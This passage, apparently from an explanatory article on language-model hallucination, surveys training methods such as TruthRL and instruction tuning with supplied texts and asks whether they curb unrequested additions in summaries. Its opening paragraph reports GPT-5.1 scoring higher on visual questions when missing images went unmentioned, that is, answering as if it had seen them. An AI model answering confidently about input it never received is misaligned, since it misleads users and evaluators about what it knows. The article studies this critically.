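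Models can still earn points on ordinary benchmarks by answering questions about missing images. The Decoder reports on a separate study in which researchers gave the later GPT-5.1 visual questions without the images. The model scored higher when nobody mentioned that the image was missing than when the researchers told it to guess. A developer who chose models by such scores would favour the behaviour that OpenAI had tried to remove.

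### Training on supplied text

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues; Chen, Asai and colleagues; and Wei and colleagues all designed rewards for factual questions or requests. TruthRL gave models documents in some tests, but it scored answers by whether they were right. None of the three studies counted unrequested details that a model added to a summary or rewrite. Of the remedies above, only the grounding instruction has a measured effect on claims added to an otherwise supported answer, and that measurement comes from a pilot with 30 cases.

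None of these training methods penalises true additions to a supplied text or rewards a model for tracking where its details came from.

The closest work, *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2026), compares training examples that include a supplied text with examples that don't. It found that training with supplied texts made language models attend more strongly to the text and rely less on knowledge stored in their weights. It also reports that a system for describing images hallucinated less when built on a model trained this way.

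A model trained on supplied texts might leave King's 15 wins out of a summary because it draws less on its weights in general, without having learned to tell that the number wasn't in the article. Drawing less on its weights is a disadvantage when there is no text to rely on. The researchers got better overall results with two models, one for requests that come with a text and one for requests that don't, than with a single model trained on a mixture.
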